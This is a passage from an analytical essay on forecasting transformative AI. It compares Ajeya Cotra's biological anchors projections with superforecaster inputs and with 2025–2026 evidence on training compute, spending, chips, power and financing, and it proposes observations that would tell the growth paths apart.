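The clearest evidence of how these inputs affect the date comes from putting the tournament's forecasts into Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the probability that developers can afford enough compute for transformative AI by each year:

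| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, fastest end of their ranges | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, slowest end of their ranges | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The estimate of required compute is the same in every row. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, so the 40-year delay in the median comes entirely from spending and prices, mostly from spending. The experts' forecasts gave similar results, except that the fastest end of their ranges gave a 51% chance by 2050.

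Spending explains most of the gap between the superforecasters' and Cotra's projections for the largest run in 2050. On the superforecasters' path, a developer spends $300 million and gets about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In Cotra's original version, spending has reached its cap of 1% of US GDP, or about $550 billion, and buys about 2.2 × 10³² FLOP, which is 13,000 times as much. Spending accounts for a factor of about 1,800, and cheaper chips for a factor of about 7. With Cotra's 2022 price, the factor for chips rises to nearly 70.

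The gap in spending is partly because the superforecasters started from $35 million instead of $1 billion, a difference of about 29x. Their slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of 64 by 2050. At their rate, spending would not reach the cap until about 2190.

Faster growth in spending moves the dates earlier, but by much less, because Cotra's model caps spending. In the model, spending doubles every two years and reaches the cap in about 2042. If it tripled every year from 2025, it would reach the cap in about 2030, and the two paths would be the same from 2042 onward. A median of about 2050 would therefore hardly change. The probabilities for the years before 2042 would rise, since the largest affordable run in 2035 would be about eleven times larger. Underestimating the growth of spending can explain why Cotra gave too little probability to early dates, but not why her median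 was 2050.

The model sets no such limit on the price of compute. Once spending reaches the cap, effective compute grows about 1.8x a year, and cheaper chips account for about half of that growth. At that rate, Cotra's 2022 correction, which raised FLOP per dollar 9.4-fold, would bring the median forward by about four years, and the 3.2-fold error measured for Grok 4 would bring it forward by about two. Cotra moved her median by ten years and listed the price correction last among her reasons, which is consistent with these estimates.

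Cotra's critics had raised related objections before the newer data came in. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. That is fair for the years after 2042, when much of the model's projected growth in compute comes from cheaper chips, but it matters less if transformative AI arrives well before then. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that she used single values for the rates at which compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve. He thought this made the model overconfident, because a range of rates would have produced a wider range of dates.

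All these effects depend on how much compute transformative AI needs. If the requirement is near the low end of Cotra's distribution, even the slow growth that the superforecasters forecast is compatible with very early dates. If it is near the high end, developers reach the spending cap long before they meet the requirement, and the price of chips matters more.

### Objections to blaming one input

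Some readers of Alexander's post doubted that fixing one number would have fixed Cotra's forecast. One suggested that social pressure had more or less settled her conclusion in advance, so if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to do this because she had only one study of algorithmic progress in modern AI. The reader pointed out that her 2022 revision made about five changes that all shortened her timeline, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020.

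The 2022 revision shows that she had choices, but not that she made them to reach a particular date. She published her spreadsheets so that others could change the inputs.

Another reader thought Alexander had given ChatGPT too little credit. Its success in late 2022 caused a surge of investment, and the reader argued that an earlier forecast could reasonably have expected less. Alexander answered that Cotra had predicted the size of the largest model of 2025 almost exactly. That is true, though she overestimated its cost.

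Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had criticized Cotra's method from the start, objected that training compute was the wrong thing to extrapolate. He had expected new techniques to use computing power in ways the model didn't include. In the comments, he gave reasoning models as an example, because they improve by working longer on each answer and by learning from successful attempts. Alexander had mentioned a 2024 jump in the length of tasks that AI systems could complete, but considered it too small to be a major cause of the error. He revised that part of the post slightly after Yudkowsky's comment.

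Another critic of Alexander made the same point with compute estimates. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation of GPT used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If progress continued anyway, some of it must have come from something other than more training compute. One reply was that longer reasoning had provided about two years of progress almost for free but could not keep doing so, because running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

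If Yudkowsky is right, compute growth and algorithmic progress together don't account for all of the improvement. A forecaster could treat reasoning as another algorithmic gain, but Epoch AI's estimate of 3x a year came from earlier data on the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and it may not capture gains that depend on how long a model runs after training.

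## Checking the projections for the years after 2025

The measurements up to 2025 can't test the second half of Cotra's projection, in which growth in the largest training run falls to about 1.9x a year. More than a year has passed since xAI released Grok 4, so there is now some evidence, but less than for earlier years because developers have disclosed less about their recent runs.

### Where each path leads by 2030

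The largest training run of 2030 would use about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP under Cotra's 2020 inputs. If training compute instead grew 5x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP after five years, nearly 180 times Cotra's figure. The last column below shows how many chips a developer would need to finish each run in nine months at 40% of peak speed. The unit is H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total speed.

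| Path | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Chips for a nine-month run (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 inputs | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1 million |
| Grok 4, then 1.9x a year | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI's 2022 projection with a slowdown | 5 × 10²⁸ | 5 million |
| Cotra, 2022 inputs | 9 × 10²⁸ | 9 million |
| Grok 4, then 4x a year | 5 × 10²⁹ | 54 million |
| Grok 4, then 5x a year | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 170 million |

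Cotra's 2022 price correction made her forecast for 2025 almost eight times too high. Her corrected forecast for 2030 would still turn out right if training compute grew about 2.8x a year from Grok 4's level.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates how large a training run the available power, chips and data would allow by the end of the decade. It also covers latency, the unavoidable delay as signals pass through the chips, which limits how many training steps fit into a given time.

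| Constraint | What one developer could obtain by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

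Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. It expected power to limit the size of runs first, followed by chip manufacturing. It did not try to determine whether developers would be willing to invest that much.

Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take growth of 3.0x a year from Grok 4. At 5x a year, training runs would pass that size in early 2029 and be eight times larger than it by the end of 2030. That is near the top of the range for power spread across several sites, and more than a single campus could power. Cotra's projection of 9 × 10²⁷ is below every range in the table, so if growth slows to her rate, physical limits are unlikely to be the reason.

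### Which runs since Grok 4 have public estimates

Grok 4 is still at the top of Epoch AI's list, and the only public compute figure higher than Grok 4's is second-hand. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, relays New York Times calculations that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took "nearly an octillion" operations, or just under 10²⁷. Parekh adds that this is fifty million times the 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018, which gives 9 × 10²⁶.

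If the estimates are taken at face value, Astra used about twice as much compute as Grok 4 did fourteen months earlier, which is growth of 1.7x to 1.8x a year, almost exactly what Cotra projected. But this rate is very imprecise, because both estimates are uncertain and the period is short. With the range of 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, growth could be anywhere from nothing to 3.2x a year. If the Astra estimate is three times too low, an ordinary error for this kind of estimate, growth from Grok 4's central figure would be about 4.7x a year.

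Growth rates are steadier when measured over a longer period. From GPT-3 to Astra, the training compute of the largest run with a public estimate grew 3.6x a year, compared with 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Some of that drop would occur in any period without a clear new record, and another developer may have trained a larger model than Astra whose size no one has estimated.

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. Data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, according to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the 5x figure mostly describes 2020 to early 2025, when Cotra also expected fast growth. It is not evidence that the trend continued through 2026.

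### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing the hundredfold jumps between earlier GPT generations would have taken a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, though the exact numbers are uncertain.

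On this account, the reason is that OpenAI found a way to improve a model with less additional compute. Around September 2024, researchers worked out how to scale post-training (everything after pre-training), using the techniques behind reasoning models. Post-training had until then used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so tripling it took about a hundredth as much additional compute as tripling pre-training, and was now at least as useful.

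Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give the same overall performance. (The usual estimate for GPT-4.5's cost is about twice as high, but the argument only needs the ratio.)

OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 by applying new post-training techniques to a smaller model, but it could also have applied them to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks it used a smaller model mostly to save time. Post-training needs many experiments and carefully designed data, and the experiments are slower and more expensive on a larger model because the model has to work through every practice task. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding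 than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded that as a disaster.

Epoch AI expected the detour to be short. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training catches up with it in eight months, after which tripling it again takes about as much compute as tripling the whole run. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If the figure for Astra is right, the prediction came true, since Astra used about 3.5 times the 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated from GPT-4.5's chip-hours. That would mean compute grew 2.3x a year between the two releases, which is closer to Cotra's rate than to 5x.

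OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. A developer's spending on compute can therefore nearly double in a year when the final training run for its flagship model shrinks.

What counts as one training run is also becoming less clear. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, which Epoch AI thinks is plausible, anyone estimating the smaller model's training compute has to decide whether to include the compute used to train the large model.

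### What chip sales, data centers and budgets can show

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips. If the largest training run used a constant share of the stock's computing time, its compute would grow about as fast as the stock.

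The largest run's share of the world's chip-hours can grow, though. Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours, only about a quarter of one percent of what the world's chips could supply in a year. If the largest run grew 5x a year and the stock of chips 3x, that share would rise 13-fold in five years, to about 3%. Chip sales are therefore consistent with both paths for several years. They become a more useful check toward 2030, when the fast path would need a large part of all the chips sold.

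The size of the largest data center gives a firmer estimate, though only of how big a run one site could host. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s (H100e). At 40% of peak speed, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, ten times Grok 4's total. It could finish the run that Cotra's 2020 inputs imply for 2030 in less than six months, so whether the largest run reaches that size before 2030 depends on what developers choose to do.

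A company's largest training run can use less compute than its largest site has, or more. SpaceXAI has rented all of the older Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year according to Epoch AI, which suggests that it did not think training a bigger Grok was the best use of every chip. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explaining that no single cluster had enough compute, so OpenAI had to train across several.

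A developer's whole fleet gives a better upper bound on training compute than a single building does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. At 40% of peak speed, that fleet would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 days. OpenAI had enough chips to make Astra several times larger, so it must have preferred to use them for other things.

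Developers' spending is the most current of these measures. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing 3x a year. If the price of compute falls as chips improve, 3x growth in dollars buys more than 4x growth in FLOP, so these rates are easily high enough to pay for the fast path.

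The projections may overstate growth in compute for 2026, because hourly prices for chips have risen about 30% this year. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic arranged $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. Cotra's model assumes that FLOP per dollar improves smoothly, so it doesn't account for shortages, when developers can pay more for the same chips.

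The larger problem is that the totals don't show how much went into any one training run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion went to serving customers, and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool and doesn't separate training from research.

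Denain and Wu found that final runs took about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI and 22.6% at MiniMax. As a rough guess, the same shares of Anthropic's $5.9 billion would be $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion, enough for 4 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed. This total, which would have to cover all of Anthropic's final runs in that half-year, is about the size of Grok 4 or Astra. Anthropic's accounts can therefore be explained without a much larger run, although a company that put half of its research money into one run could have paid for 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

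### Arguments that growth will slow, and the replies

A developer can make a run larger by letting it go on longer, but only up to a point. If a company has a release date in mind, it can start now with today's chips and algorithms, or wait and start with better ones. Waiting costs training time. If the two together improve by a factor *g* each year, waiting becomes the better choice once the planned run is longer than

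**longest sensible run (in years) = 1 / ln(*g*)**

With algorithms improving 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, *g* is about 4, and the formula gives a maximum training time of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This is Epoch AI's central estimate, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training time has been growing 1.4x a year and at that rate would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

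Developers could make up for this by adding chips faster, either by building training clusters more quickly or by spreading runs over more clusters. They also have more room to lengthen runs than the trend suggests. Grok 4's estimated chip-hours equal only about 51 days on all of xAI's 200,000 chips, so a developer could still make a run several times longer without passing nine months.

Chips spend more of their time exchanging data as their number grows, which limits how far a training run can scale by adding them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* summarizes a paper by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who estimate that with present technology a three-month run can't efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest run reaches that size in late 2027 on the 5x path, and after 2030 on Cotra's 2020 path. A nine-month run or better networks would allow more,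 so the estimate is a reason to expect the 5x path to become harder to follow, but it doesn't set a date when that path must end.

The power a future run would need can be estimated from a past one. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, each of which needed about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips in 2030 to be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, so power would increase 200-fold, to about 6 gigawatts. The same method gives about 45 gigawatts for the 5x path and less than 0.3 gigawatts for Cotra's.

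OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. A 6-gigawatt run would take about half of that forecast capacity, which is demanding but imaginable. Epoch AI also argued that a developer willing to plan three to five years ahead could pay for new gas or solar plants, since powering the chips would add only about 40% to their cost. That argument works for a 6-gigawatt run, but a 45-gigawatt run would require one developer to obtain more power for a single model than the entire US data center industry used on average in 2024.

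Capital is the more immediate worry. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends on borrowing or new revenue. Investors became more cautious in October 2026. Technology stocks fell sharply that month, and the newsletter *The AI Landscape* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion.

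Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) responds with the example of Anthropic. The company announced a $50 billion program when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders supplied nearly all of the money. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic leases, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. They lent $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. This is good evidence that a fast-growing developer can borrow far more than it earns. But most of the money depended on Broadcom's promise, and lenders committed much of it in early 2026, before share prices fell in the autumn. Anthropic's spending commitments have since reached about $895 billion.

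The two paths depend on capital markets to different degrees because the runs at the end of them differ so much in cost. If FLOP per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year from Grok 4, Cotra's 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.2 billion in 2030, which Anthropic already spends on compute in eleven days. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $27 billion. The 5x path needs a run costing about $210 billion. If final runs still took a tenth of research compute, the developer would spend about $2 trillion a year on research compute, twice what the whole industry is investing in chips and data centers in 2026.

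The 5x path would also run short of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year until the end of 2027, and spending then stays flat while chips improve 1.4x a year, manufacturers will have sold about 400 million H100e by the end of 2029. A 2 × 10²⁹ run would occupy 5% of them for nine months, but a 1.6 × 10³⁰ run would occupy about 40%. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they can't grow faster than the industry, so continuing at 4x a year would require capital spending to more than double annually from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

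The remaining argument is that developers will use new chips for experiments and for serving customers instead of larger runs. GPT-5 is the clearest example so far, and the share of OpenAI's compute going to research fell to about half in 2025. Anthropic has moved the other way. Serving customers accounted for up to 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, while the rest of its compute spending, excluding free users, grew about fivefold. Part of that increase comes from staff using Claude for their own work, so not all of it supports training.

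A fall in the share of compute going to final runs slows growth only temporarily. If a company cuts the share from 20% to 10%, its largest run is half as large as it would otherwise have been, which at 5x a year sets growth back about five months. To bring the long-run rate down to 1.9x, the share would have to keep shrinking by a large factor every year. A small share also leaves room for a rebound if pre-training or reinforcement learning on a very large scale becomes worthwhile again. Epoch AI expected the old trend to return for this reason, "though perhaps not for long".

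In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI judged that growth would probably continue to the end of the decade, and named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not. Its earlier *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios for the hardware used for the largest training run. In the median scenario, compute grows 4.6x a year and the cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. In the conservative scenario, progress disappoints and spending levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, spending reaches $1 trillion. Epoch AI had lowered the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that the first versions would have required an unreasonable amount of power.

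Epoch AI's conservative spending scenario is the closest to Cotra's path on cost. Chips worth $30 billion lose roughly $2 billion to $6 billion in value during a run of three to nine months, compared with the $5.7 billion in 2020 dollars that she projected. But if FLOP per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year, $2 billion to $6 billion would buy about 1.5 × 10²⁸ to 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, more than the 9 × 10²⁷ that follows from Cotra's 2020 inputs.

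On this evidence, growth in training compute of either 5x or 1.9x a year to 2030 looks unlikely. Growth of around 3x a year, which would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, fits the limits on chips and money better.

### Observations that would separate the paths

Starting from Grok 4, the paths separate by a factor of about 2.6 every year:

| Date | 1.9x a year (FLOP) | 3x a year (FLOP) | 5x a year (FLOP) |
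|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 9.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| July 2027 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| July 2028 | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ |

Even a good estimate of one run's compute can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so Astra is only weak evidence for the 1.9x path, although its reported size falls on it. The projections in the outer columns will differ sevenfold by mid-2027 and eighteenfold by mid-2028, and the latter gap is too large to be explained by ordinary estimation error.

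A credible estimate above 10²⁸ FLOP before the end of 2027 would rule out the slowdown Cotra projected, since her path doesn't reach that size until about 2030. Confirming the slowdown is harder, because if no such estimate appears, a developer may still have done such a run without describing it, as has often happened since 2025. A developer could remove this uncertainty without revealing anything about its model by publishing the number of chips and the length of the run, which is about as much as outsiders had for GPT-4.

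Data center construction gives an earlier signal, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. The sites for the largest run of 2030 will therefore have to be under construction by 2028, and they will be visible in satellite images. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, would be enough for a nine-month run of 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about six sites of that size working together, and a run on the 5x path would need about 46. If nothing much larger than Hyperion is under construction by the middle of 2028, growth cannot stay on the 5x path through 2030, regardless of what developers disclose.

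Large data centers alone wouldn't confirm that the largest training runs are growing fast, because developers could use them for experiments and for serving customers. The most useful number for checking this would be the share of research compute that goes into final runs, updated each year. Anthropic's filing comes close to providing this number but doesn't. If the share stays around 10% while budgets keep tripling, the largest runs must be growing about as fast as the budgets, even if no developer publishes the size of one.
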